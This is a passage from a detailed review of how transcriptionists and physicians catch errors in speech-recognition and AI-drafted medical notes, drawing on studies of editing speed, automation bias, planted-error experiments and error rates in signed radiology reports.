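Crane's team also timed the radiologists, who took about 27 seconds to edit and sign a report straight from the software, and 11 seconds if a transcriptionist had corrected it first. Crane presented the difference as time saved for the radiologists. But the transcriptionists handled 18 reports an hour, which is 200 seconds for each one. They spent part of that time playing the audio and formatting the text, yet a radiologist who edits and signs an uncorrected draft in 27 seconds can hardly be checking it as thoroughly as a transcriptionist would.

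### When a draft saves time

A simple calculation shows how Mohr's result and the later claims could both be true. Suppose that typing a word from the recording takes *t* seconds, checking a word in a draft takes *c* seconds, and fixing an error takes a further *f* seconds. If the draft has *e* errors per word, editing is faster when:

c + (e × f) < t

For correcting to be faster than typing, the draft must have fewer than (t − c) / f errors per word. A faster typist therefore needs a draft with fewer errors.

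Suppose it takes one second to check a word and ten to fix an error, while a fast typist needs two seconds to type a word and a slow one needs three. These timings are invented but reasonable.

| Errors per 100 words in the draft | Editing time per word | Fast typist's output when editing | Slow typist's output when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1.74 seconds | 115% | 172% |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 100% | 150% |
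| 15 | 2.5 seconds | 80% | 120% |
| 20 | 3 seconds | 67% | 100% |

The first row uses the error rate of the 2016 drafts in Boston and Colorado. At that rate, even the fast typist saves a little time by editing, much as Weishar reported. Software from the time of Mohr's trial was often worse. Three dictation programs had error rates between 7 and 15 percent in a test published in 2000, which Johnson and colleagues include in their review. At the upper end of that range, a fast typist would lose time by switching to editing.

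The calculation assumes that everyone edits at the same speed and that all errors take equally long to fix, neither of which is true. It also doesn't account for the time an editor may save by missing errors. Someone who checks less carefully will look more productive unless an audit of the finished notes reveals the errors they missed.

Research outside medicine supports the idea of a break-even point, but puts it higher. Gaur and colleagues (2016) found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were slower when they started from the software's output than when they typed from scratch, unless its word error rate was under 30 percent. They also warned that people may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth correcting. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a paper on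 live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, repeats the 30 percent threshold and says that current software reliably stays below it.

Hospitals shouldn't rely on that figure, because professional transcriptionists presumably type faster than the average crowd worker, which lowers their break-even point. The programs in the 2000 test all had error rates well under 30 percent, yet software of that generation still slowed Mohr's staff down.

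*Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022) timed work on recordings that mixed English with an endangered language. For a 30-minute recording, marking where each language occurred and transcribing the English took 2.95 hours by hand and 2.36 hours with software, a saving of 20 percent. The transcribers had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting transcripts of the same speaker, so they had the "ear" that David describes.

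*Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found that editing took 1.52 seconds per word when software had made the transcript and 1.32 seconds when a person had. This suggests that a machine's draft needs more work than a human one, although the times for individual speeches varied by far more than 0.2 seconds. The figures appear to leave out the time people spent typing the transcripts, so they don't show that typing is faster overall.

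Drafts as good as those produced in 2016 probably save transcriptionists time, and a gain of a third is believable for people who type at an average speed. But the evidence for a gain in hospitals comes from people describing their own projects, and the only randomised trial found a loss.

### Catching the doctor's own mistakes

The transcriptionists' 94 percent catch rate in the 2016 notes doesn't count the times they noticed that the doctor had said the wrong thing. For example, a doctor may describe an injured right knee and then dictate a plan to operate on the left. The transcriptionist can't tell from the recording which is correct, so they have to spot the contradiction and flag it.

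Editing may make such mistakes harder to notice. David told Schaeffer (2008), in *Getting in Tune*, that transcriptionists had described thinking differently in the two jobs. They judged whether the doctor's words made sense when they typed, but whether the draft matched those words when they edited. An editor who checks only for a match could approve a perfect copy of a mistaken dictation. Vance told Chavis that editors needed to make both checks and look at the whole report to see whether its parts fitted together. David's account was secondhand, and he hadn't tested whether editors catch fewer of these mistakes than typists do.

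If the transcriptionist misses a mistake, the physician may miss it too. David told Schaeffer he had heard that doctors often signed documents without reading them closely, or at all.

In the 2007 survey, about four in five transcriptionists said that at least some of the doctors' recordings they handled had a wrong drug or dose. One in five said that at least half had incomplete patient identification. David cautions that these are impressions and don't establish how often the mistakes occur.

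David and colleagues (2014), in *Error rates in physician dictation*, asked 79 transcriptionists to record the errors they found in 2,391 dictations during one standard working day, using a common template. The paper reports about 315,000 errors per million dictations, which is roughly 750 errors in the whole sample, or 0.3 per dictation. The share of dictations with any error was presumably lower, since some would have had more than one.

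The count is rough. David and colleagues picked the transcriptionists for their expertise, and no second person checked how they classified the errors. The transcription companies and industry organisations that cooperated in the project had an interest in showing that doctors need checking. On the other hand, transcriptionists can record only the mistakes they notice. If a doctor dictates a plausible but wrong dose and never contradicts it, the recording contains no sign of the mistake.

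Even so, 0.3 mistakes per dictation is enough to matter. The edited notes from 2016 had about 0.2 clinically significant errors each. If editors had left in all the doctors' mistakes that David's transcriptionists found, those mistakes could have caused comparable trouble, though many may have been harmless.

Roop's account of the study includes figures that seem to favour typing. For inpatient records, she reports 153 critical errors and 403 major ones with speech editing, compared with 20 and 82 with transcription. The most common critical errors were wrong patient names, drug names and doses. The study examined only dictations that went through transcriptionists, so it can't support Roop's claim that doctors using speech recognition alone make critical errors at a much higher rate than experienced transcriptionists.

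The counts also don't show that typing is safer than editing, because Roop doesn't report how many dictations went through each process. If 88 percent of the inpatient dictations were edited and 12 percent typed, the two methods had the same rate of critical errors. If half were edited and half typed, the rate with editing was nearly eight times as high.

It also isn't clear whether doctors or the software made these errors. Roop introduces them as doctors' dictation errors, but the AHDI president she quotes calls them speech recognition errors that transcriptionists had corrected. If the software made some of them, we would expect more in the edited group, since typists don't start from a software draft. The transcriptionists had found every error on the list, so a higher count could also mean that the editors were checking more carefully.

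## Why people checking a draft miss errors

People who edited speech recognition drafts noticed early on that a wrong word on the screen could change what they thought they heard. Hurley (2009), in *Speech Recognition*, reported on a joint task force of two American transcription trade bodies and described a "complacency factor" in editing. Editors easily trusted the software's text, and the brain could be tricked into believing that the doctor had spoken the words in the draft. George Catuogno, who chaired the group, told Hurley that this could introduce errors that ordinary typing would not. He also saw an offsetting benefit, because the software gets some words right that a typist would get wrong.

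This was the experience of people in the trade, and the task force was still collecting data. Few experiments have directly studied transcriptionists' attention. Explanations for missed errors come mostly from psychology laboratories and studies of doctors using AI, so they apply to transcriptionists only by analogy.

The 2016 notes from Boston and Colorado offer an indirect test of the effect Hurley described. If reading a draft can make editors think they heard what it says, plausible errors should survive editing more often than nonsense. But transcriptionists removed nearly the same share of both, while physicians, who generally worked without the audio, mostly caught the nonsense. Listening to the recording seems to protect editors from most of the effect, although the count may have missed some plausible errors.

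### Reading for meaning

Skilled readers don't inspect every letter. In *Detection errors on the word the* (1976), the psychologist Alice Healy asked people to mark every "t" in a passage. They missed it unusually often in the word "the", which suggests that readers take in very common words as whole units. The same habit makes familiar phrases hard to proofread, because the reader understands them before checking what is on the page.

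Speech recognition errors are mostly real words in the wrong place, so they don't look odd the way misspellings do. The small words that people read least carefully include "no" and "not". But Healy's experiment was about letters, so we can't infer from it how often a doctor would overlook a missing "no".

Text from a large language model may be even harder to check, because its grammar and tone are nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes people more likely to accept a wrong output, but it found no studies that tested this directly.

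Some indirect evidence comes from replies to patients' messages that AI drafted for clinicians to use or discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an AI system for finding errors in such drafts. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the rest, so clinicians were evidently rejecting many of the bad ones. But errors of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. For example, some drafts didn't tell patients that they needed more urgent care or what to do if their symptoms got worse. The researchers had expected this, since obvious flaws put clinicians off more than subtle ones do. The error counts came from the AI system, though, so they depend on its accuracy.

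Many of these errors are omissions, which leave no wrong word to notice. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI-drafted discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul and found omissions in six. Six physicians had also written notes manually, and 21 of their 36 notes on those six cases (58 percent) left out the same item as the AI draft. Song and colleagues took this to mean that the items mattered little. That may be true, but a physician who wouldn't think to include a fact is also unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

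### Rare errors and long sessions

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one than when half did. When targets are rare, people decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

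Proofreading differs from searching pictures, but if the effect occurs in both, better software will make each remaining error harder to catch.

Better software may not make the final notes more accurate, because reviewers who see fewer errors may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a draft note contains ten errors and the reviewer catches 90 percent, leaving one. New software halves the number of errors to five, but the reviewer, who now sees fewer of them, catches only 80 percent, which again leaves one. These figures are only an illustration, since no one has measured how steeply catch rates fall as drafts improve.

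Attention also fades over time. Norman Mackworth studied this because radar operators were missing signals. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face and reported when it made a double jump. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour.

A physician approving a long queue of notes, nearly all of them correct, is more like Mackworth's volunteers than a transcriptionist who is kept much busier by correcting an error every 14 words. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day on average, and even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 percent of subtle errors that matter clinically. The paper lists fatigue and work stress among the causes of error in radiology reports, but doesn't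 compare reports read early and late in the day.

### Too little time

A reviewer in a hurry can check fewer facts against the record. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) imitated this time pressure at NYU Langone Health in New York in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Ten trainee doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. For each patient, they had ten minutes to read the record and then three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one by a language model and one by the patient's own doctors. They didn't know which was which.

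The trainees changed 31.5 percent of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8 percent in the doctors' summaries. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI summaries more complete but somewhat worse for invented or wrong content. They preferred the doctors' summary on that point in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI's in 19, and saw no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight.

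Small and colleagues called this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead rushed clinicians to make more documentation errors. The evidence about time pressure is weak because no group edited without a time limit. They also didn't count the false statements in the unedited drafts. The AI summaries may have contained more of them to begin with, and the trainees may have caught the same share in both sets of drafts.

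Clinicians can also notice an error and still fail to fix it. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described spotting problems in an AI-written note when they couldn't edit it. One had to keep a mental list of what to add and remove, and wondered whether to make the changes between patients or at the end of the day: "Will I remember it until then?"

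### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Hurley's word "complacency" has a more exact meaning in research on automation. Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less closely because it is usually right, as when an editor stops listening carefully. Automation bias means accepting the machine's output over evidence that contradicts it, as when an editor clearly hears "ten" but leaves "two" because the software wrote it. The finished note looks the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from a count of missed errors which one occurred.

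Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. People whose system was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system alternated between reliable and unreliable periods. Volunteers did much better when they only had to watch the engines. A physician signing notes between patients is more like the volunteers with several tasks than a transcriptionist is, because checking the draft is the transcriptionist's main job.

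*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies that found automation bias even when people had only one task, and more of it when the output was harder to verify.

The largest effects in doctors come from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

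| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, looking at the image itself, got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no column for radiologists working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is harm from bad advice and how much is help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without any.

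People may defer to bad advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Physicians could therefore be just as trusting of a note edited by a transcriptionist, as van Terheyden expected to be.

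### Clinicians given faulty AI text

Planting errors in AI text and counting how many the reviewers fix is a closer test of draft checking than asking them to rate mammograms. Biro and colleagues did this with primary care physicians in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). The physicians answered simulated patient messages, starting from AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Most of the physicians missed at least some of the errors, and some sent faulty drafts unchanged. They may have been less careful than usual because the patients weren't real, but they also weren't under the time pressure of having patients waiting.

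*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 percent of participants consulted the suggestions.

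Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over six cases, but the flawed suggestions contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

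A smaller study found no such loss. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave one radiologist and two trainees 20 chest CT scans. Each reader reported some scans from a standard template and others from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts had one to three planted errors. An independent radiologist checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with AI drafts.

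The result is encouraging, but those averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, far too few to rule out a harmful effect. Acosta and colleagues also don't report what share of the planted errors the readers removed. Unusually, the study compared two kinds of pre-written text, either of which could mislead, and had no group writing from a blank page. The standard template describes a normal scan, so it is wrong about every abnormality until the reader changes it. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, which one of them had co-founded.

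Song and colleagues used 50 AI drafts without planting any errors in them, and the drafts included one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. The fabrication was easier to catch than it would usually be, because the physicians had written their own notes on the same cases earlier in the study, with only an hour's break before the second session.

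The draft still shaped what they wrote. Five of the six produced edited notes that were closer to the AI draft than to their own earlier notes. Independent physicians, who didn't know which version was which, rated the edited notes slightly less correct than the untouched drafts, at 4.38 against 4.45 out of 5. The raters didn't agree closely about correctness, so the difference may mean little. But their ratings provide no evidence that editing, which took a median of half a minute, made the notes more correct overall.

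### Do motivated experts catch most errors?

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about accuracy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none.

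The transcriptionists' 94 percent catch rate fits this pattern, since they were trained workers doing their normal job while listening to the recording. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit it, because those radiologists were also experts on a familiar task. One possible reason is that rating a mammogram involves judgement, so an expert can convince themselves that a neighbouring category is right, whereas an editor can replay the audio to check whether the doctor said "ten" or "two".

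Radiologists whose only task is to find errors also do well, but they miss some. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating AI-written radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted.

| Planted errors per report | Average number the radiologists marked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

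If the planted errors were spread evenly within each range, the radiologists made about 87 marks for every 100 planted errors in the reports with the fewest errors, and about 70 for every 100 in the reports with the most. Some marks may have been for things the researchers hadn't planted, so the true catch rates could be lower. Everyday reviewers have a harder task, because they are also trying to finish the report and don't expect an error in most of what they read.

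*RadMatch* also shows a weakness in testing reviewers with planted errors. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. A reviewer who leaves a planted error in a draft may have seen it and decided it didn't matter, so experiments that count only uncorrected errors can make reviewers look less observant than they are.

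Planted errors are also probably far more common than real ones. The Pakistani trial put errors in half of its cases, and the mammogram experiment put them in 30 percent of its later cases. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, such experiments understate how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. The lack of real stakes has the opposite effect, and no study has shown which effect is larger.

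Reviewers' confidence isn't a good guide to a draft's accuracy either. Atiku and colleagues report that independent audits of speech recognition often found more errors than users had perceived.

### What might help

Reviewers can be misled by a machine's mistakes even after training that goes well beyond a simple warning. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on the abilities of language models and how to evaluate their output critically, but flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. It also notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

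Practice at finding errors might help more than general instruction. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes that medical students correct AI-written notes with planted errors, starting with one obvious type and moving on to subtler ones. Students would also rate their own thoroughness and then see how many errors they had caught. The proposal is untested. In October 2026, Raka and colleagues wrote that no study had measured whether trainees catch errors in the notes they sign.

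Software can often mark the words it is least confident about to help people check a draft, but readers may then check the unmarked words less carefully. Mammography has long used software that marks suspicious areas, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help. The drafts in Acosta's study highlighted every abnormal finding, right or wrong, which could help a reader check an invented finding but not notice an omitted one.

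Another approach is to show nothing when the software has low confidence in its output, as M\*Modal's did when it left gaps in a draft. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored part of it. Unnecessary treatment fell back to the level of clinicians working without AI, but failure to treat patients who needed it remained more common. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment was a best case because the researchers withheld exactly the wrong predictions, while real software has to estimate which ones are wrong.

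Explanations haven't reliably helped people catch errors either, and an explanation from the same system can be as fluent and as wrong as the answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect of misleading answers on them, though the estimates are very imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes from other research that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

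Checking the text against its source has the best support, though no one has tested it in a randomised trial of note review. Transcriptionists check against the recording, but the source for a summary of a long hospital stay may be hundreds of notes, which no one can reread in three minutes. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker, Epic, to add citations linking facts in the AI summary to the clinical notes they came from, so a physician can quickly check a doubtful fact. The links cover only what the summary includes, so physicians still have to go back to the record to find omissions.

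## What happens when physicians edit their own dictation

With front-end speech recognition, the physician corrects the draft alone, usually just by reading it, and has to fit this in between patients or scans.

### Why hospitals gave up transcriptionists

Hospitals wanted faster notes and lower transcription bills. Human transcription is expensive and typically delays a document by hours to days, according to *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (2018), and other clinicians can't use a note until it arrives. Even Sheila Guston, president of the transcriptionists' trade body, saw the advantage. She told Knudson (2017), in *Is Speech Recognition Viable in the ED?*, that when an emergency department admits a patient, the team taking over can read the dictated note immediately.

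*Radiology reporting*, a paper on how radiologists' reports have changed, says that turnaround time became a measure of a radiology department's performance, often without reference to the quality of the reports.

AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition provides speed cost benefit advantages* describes an early estimate of the savings from voice recognition software. The mean time from transcription to approval was 26 hours with the software and 35.7 hours with a transcription service. The software cost $789,599 to set up, and the service cost $475,059 a year. The researchers concluded that the software would pay for itself in a year and eight months. That figure is the setup cost divided by the service's annual cost, so they apparently left out the cost of the radiologists' editing time. They found at least one error in 118 of 125 reports made with the software, compared with 21 of 153 from the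 service.

Some people noticed the unpaid work at the time. Elsberry (2000), in *Vocal Discord*, discussed the radiologists' new role under the heading "Unpaid labor".

### What the author knows and overlooks

Physicians have a large advantage over a transcriptionist because they know what they meant. They don't have to guess at a mumbled drug name. They can also correct "left" to "right" if they misspoke, or add a finding they forgot to dictate.

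The same knowledge can get in the way of proofreading, because someone who knows what a sentence should say may read that instead of the words on the screen. Checking the text immediately may make this worse, because people may be less likely to notice an error then. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) lists this "recency" effect among the possible causes of missed errors. Sarah Basma and colleagues in Toronto, whose research Yee describes in *Study: Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, mention a suggestion that radiologists wait six to 24 hours before reviewing.

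Lai and Vergo had hoped instead that reports would improve if radiologists signed them with the film still in view. A delay may help physicians read the words afresh, but it also weakens their memory of the case. Neither du Toit's nor Basma's team tested which effect is larger.

Physicians who return to a draft later spend much of the time adding text. *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* analysed 649 progress notes by nine physicians at two teaching hospitals in Seattle. The physicians dictated into a portable device on their rounds and edited the software's draft at a workstation when it suited them. Drafts averaged 779 words and punctuation marks, and signed notes averaged 1,151. The physicians added 40 percent of the final text while editing, mostly new material such as assessments, plans and test results, some of it copied from the patient's earlier notes.

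Only 6 percent of the final text came from edits of up to four words, the kind that correct an error or tidy the format. Each note had about 53 of these edits, and nearly half were punctuation. Edits likely to affect accuracy changed about 22 words per note, or 3 percent of the dictation. The physicians were therefore looking for small, scattered errors while composing a third of the note, which may have left them less attention for finding errors. The researchers didn't keep the recordings, so they couldn't count the errors the physicians missed.

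Emergency physicians have even less chance to concentrate. Scott Weiner, who works in a Boston emergency department, told Knudson that they often dictate in fragments, between phone calls and other patients. He strongly recommended proofreading but admitted that "no one wants to do it" because it takes so long.

### Errors left in signed notes

du Toit and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Pezzullo and colleagues that measured radiologists' reports before and after signature. Before the radiologists signed, reports dictated with speech recognition had 5.1 errors each, and 90 percent had at least one. After signature, 35 percent still had an error.

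If the faulty signed reports had two errors each, which is only a guess, Pezzullo's radiologists had removed about 86 percent of the errors. Physicians removed 29 percent in the 2016 notes from Boston and Colorado, but a transcriptionist had already taken out the easy ones. Pezzullo's radiologists still signed 35 percent of their reports with errors, while only 10 percent of the transcribed reports had any before a radiologist signed them.

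Other studies looked only at the signed text:

- **Michigan:** Leslie Quint and colleagues checked 256 CT reports, mostly on patients with known or suspected lung or oesophageal cancer. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* says that 59 reports had errors that could convey incorrect or confusing information.
- **Philadelphia:** According to AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate*, researchers found errors in 146 of 395 reports at Thomas Jefferson. All but one of the 41 senior radiologists had at least one.
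- **Mayo Clinic:** Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai (2015), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, had 13 transcriptionists proofread a random 5 percent of each radiologist's reports every month for 40 months, 213,977 reports in all.
- **Emergency medicine:** Weiner and colleagues reviewed 100 notes from 2012 and found 128 errors. They judged 19 of these critical, meaning that they could affect the patient's care.

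The table adds the self-edited reports from Basma's study in Toronto and du Toit's in Cape Town.

| Signed notes with no transcriptionist involved | Number checked | With any error | With an error the researchers considered serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, CT scans | 256 | not given | 23% |
| Toronto, breast imaging | 308 | not given | 23% |
| Cape Town, all radiology | 300 | 26% | 10% |
| Philadelphia, radiology | 395 | 37% | not given |
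| Mayo Clinic, all radiology | 213,977 | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Emergency department | 100 | 71% | 15% |

The share of notes with a serious error varies twelvefold across studies, partly because the studies sampled different kinds of notes. At the Mayo Clinic, reports on CT and similar scans were 3.4 times as likely to have an error as X-ray reports, perhaps because the scan reports are longer. The Michigan sample contained only CT reports, and the Toronto sample came from complex cases.

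The definitions differ even more. Ringler and colleagues counted an error as serious only if the transcriptionist couldn't readily work out what the radiologist had meant. That excludes errors that leave a plausible sentence, such as a dropped "no", so 1.9 percent probably understates the rate of dangerous errors. The Toronto figure may be too high. Basma's team defined major errors as those that affected understanding of the report, but 11 of the 85 they found in self-edited reports were punctuation errors, and seven were wrong tenses or plurals.

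### The software or the missing reader

Several studies found that errors were more common in self-edited reports than in transcribed ones. In Toronto, 23 percent of self-edited reports had a major error, compared with 4 percent of the 307 transcribed reports. In Cape Town, nearly 10 percent of self-edited reports had a clinically significant error, compared with 2.3 percent of 300 transcribed reports. The gap was smaller in a British study of one week's reports from 2002, where substantive errors were just over 50 percent more likely with speech recognition, according to AuntMinnie's *Study: Speech recognition boosts error rates in radiology reports*.

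In these comparisons, switching to software replaced the typist and also took away the physician's second reader. In Toronto, a team transcribed and reviewed the conventional reports, according to Medical Xpress' *Error rate higher in breast imaging reports generated by automatic speech recognition* (2011). In Cape Town, radiologists checked all reports before signing, but a transcriptionist had already listened to the dictation for the conventional ones. The radiologists there also chose which method to use, and in Toronto only 11 of the 33 people who dictated used both. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who used the software.

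A study of chest X-ray reports comes closer to separating the two effects. Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues (2012), in *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting*, sampled 100 reports by five radiologists from each of four periods:

| Who made and corrected the text | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Transcriptionist typed it | Baseline |
| Software drafted it, transcriptionist corrected it | Slightly better than baseline |
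| Software drafted it, radiologist corrected it (after three months) | 2.5 times higher |
| The same, after two years | 1.5 times higher again |

Errors did not rise when the software was introduced, but they did once transcriptionists stopped correcting its drafts. This fits the 2016 notes, in which transcriptionists removed most of the software's errors. But the comparison was between successive periods, so other changes in the department could have contributed. Only three of the 200 self-edited reports had a major error, too few to show whether major errors became more common.

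To isolate the effect of the software, Hodgson and colleagues had 35 emergency physicians in Sydney in 2015 complete tasks in an electronic record, working alone, both by speech recognition and by keyboard and mouse, in random order. Tasks took 18 percent longer with speech recognition, an average of 165 seconds compared with 140. The physicians also made 4.3 times as many errors with it, 138 compared with 32, not counting typographical errors.

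Most of this difference came from technology problems that had little to do with proofreading. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, attribute 92 of the 138 errors at least partly to technology, including the link between the dictation program and the record. Some spoken commands, for example, opened the wrong chart. Excluding the technology errors leaves 46 with speech recognition and 30 without it. The team improved the link and repeated the experiment in 2016. Simple tasks now took the same time with or without speech recognition, but complex ones still took 17 percent longer with it, and the physicians made 137 errors with it and 26 without.

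Other comparisons with typing favour dictation. *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* (Avendano, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Blackley and colleagues in which dictated notes averaged 1.5 uncorrected errors and typed notes 2.9, even though the dictated notes were longer (321 words against 181). In a randomised trial by Vogel and colleagues, 28 physicians produced 217 characters a minute with speech recognition and 173 without, but the trial didn't assess accuracy.

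Hodgson's and Blackley's results may differ partly because the two studies counted different kinds of errors. Most of the errors in Blackley's typed notes were minor misspellings, which Hodgson left out of the main count.

Losing the transcriptionist probably explains most of the extra errors in self-edited radiology reports, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from 400 chest X-ray reports in one department. A second physician may be a less effective check than a transcriptionist. In Michigan, 18 percent of reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist had a significant error, compared with 24 percent of those signed by a senior radiologist alone.

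### How many errors physicians think they leave

While Quint's team was checking the Michigan reports, it asked the department's 106 senior radiologists to estimate what share of the department's signed reports contained errors that could confuse a reader. Of the 88 who replied, 55 said 10 percent or less. Only eight chose 20 to 30 percent, the range that contained the share the team measured. For their own reports, 56 percent of respondents put the share below 5 percent.

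AuntMinnie, like du Toit and colleagues, takes this as evidence that radiologists underestimate their errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey asked about all reports and the team had checked long CT reports. The radiologists' estimates may have been more accurate for routine X-rays. But one of the radiologists then reviewed 100 of his own randomly chosen reports and found significant errors in 25 percent.

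Radiologists at Cork University Hospital in Ireland also thought they had mastered editing their own reports after three years of doing it. But they and the hospital's cancer doctors kept finding obvious errors, and a spot check confirmed the problem, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition*. Physicians who overlook an error don't find out unless someone tells them, so they can easily come to believe they catch nearly everything.

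At the 2012 conference where Momenin presented his results, the radiologist Michael McNamara was less confident. He said that his own reports averaged seven errors each, although he tried to be careful. He said of the software, "It inserts a 'no,' it drops a 'no'" (AuntMinnie, *Errors in reports are a 'sleeping giant of a problem'*).

Practice alone doesn't seem to reduce errors much. Du Toit and colleagues checked another 300 self-edited reports after four years with the same software and found errors in 24.3 percent, almost the same as before. The share with clinically significant errors fell from nearly 10 to 6 percent, but that could be chance. In Momenin's study, the error rate went up.

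### What better software has changed

The studies of signed notes used software from 2014 or earlier, and the best systems now make fewer errors. Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026), in *MedASR*, present a speech recognition model from Google that they trained on more than 4,500 hours of medical recordings, mostly physicians' dictation. These are its word error rates on recordings from speakers it hadn't encountered in training:

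| Field | MedASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whisper Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 4.6% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Family medicine | 5.8% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| Internal medicine | 8.7% | 21.3% | 44.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Whisper are older general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. The test favoured MedASR because the recordings came from the same collection as its training data. On a public set of radiology dictations, MedASR's lead over Gemini was much smaller, with an error rate of 5.2 percent against 5.9 percent.

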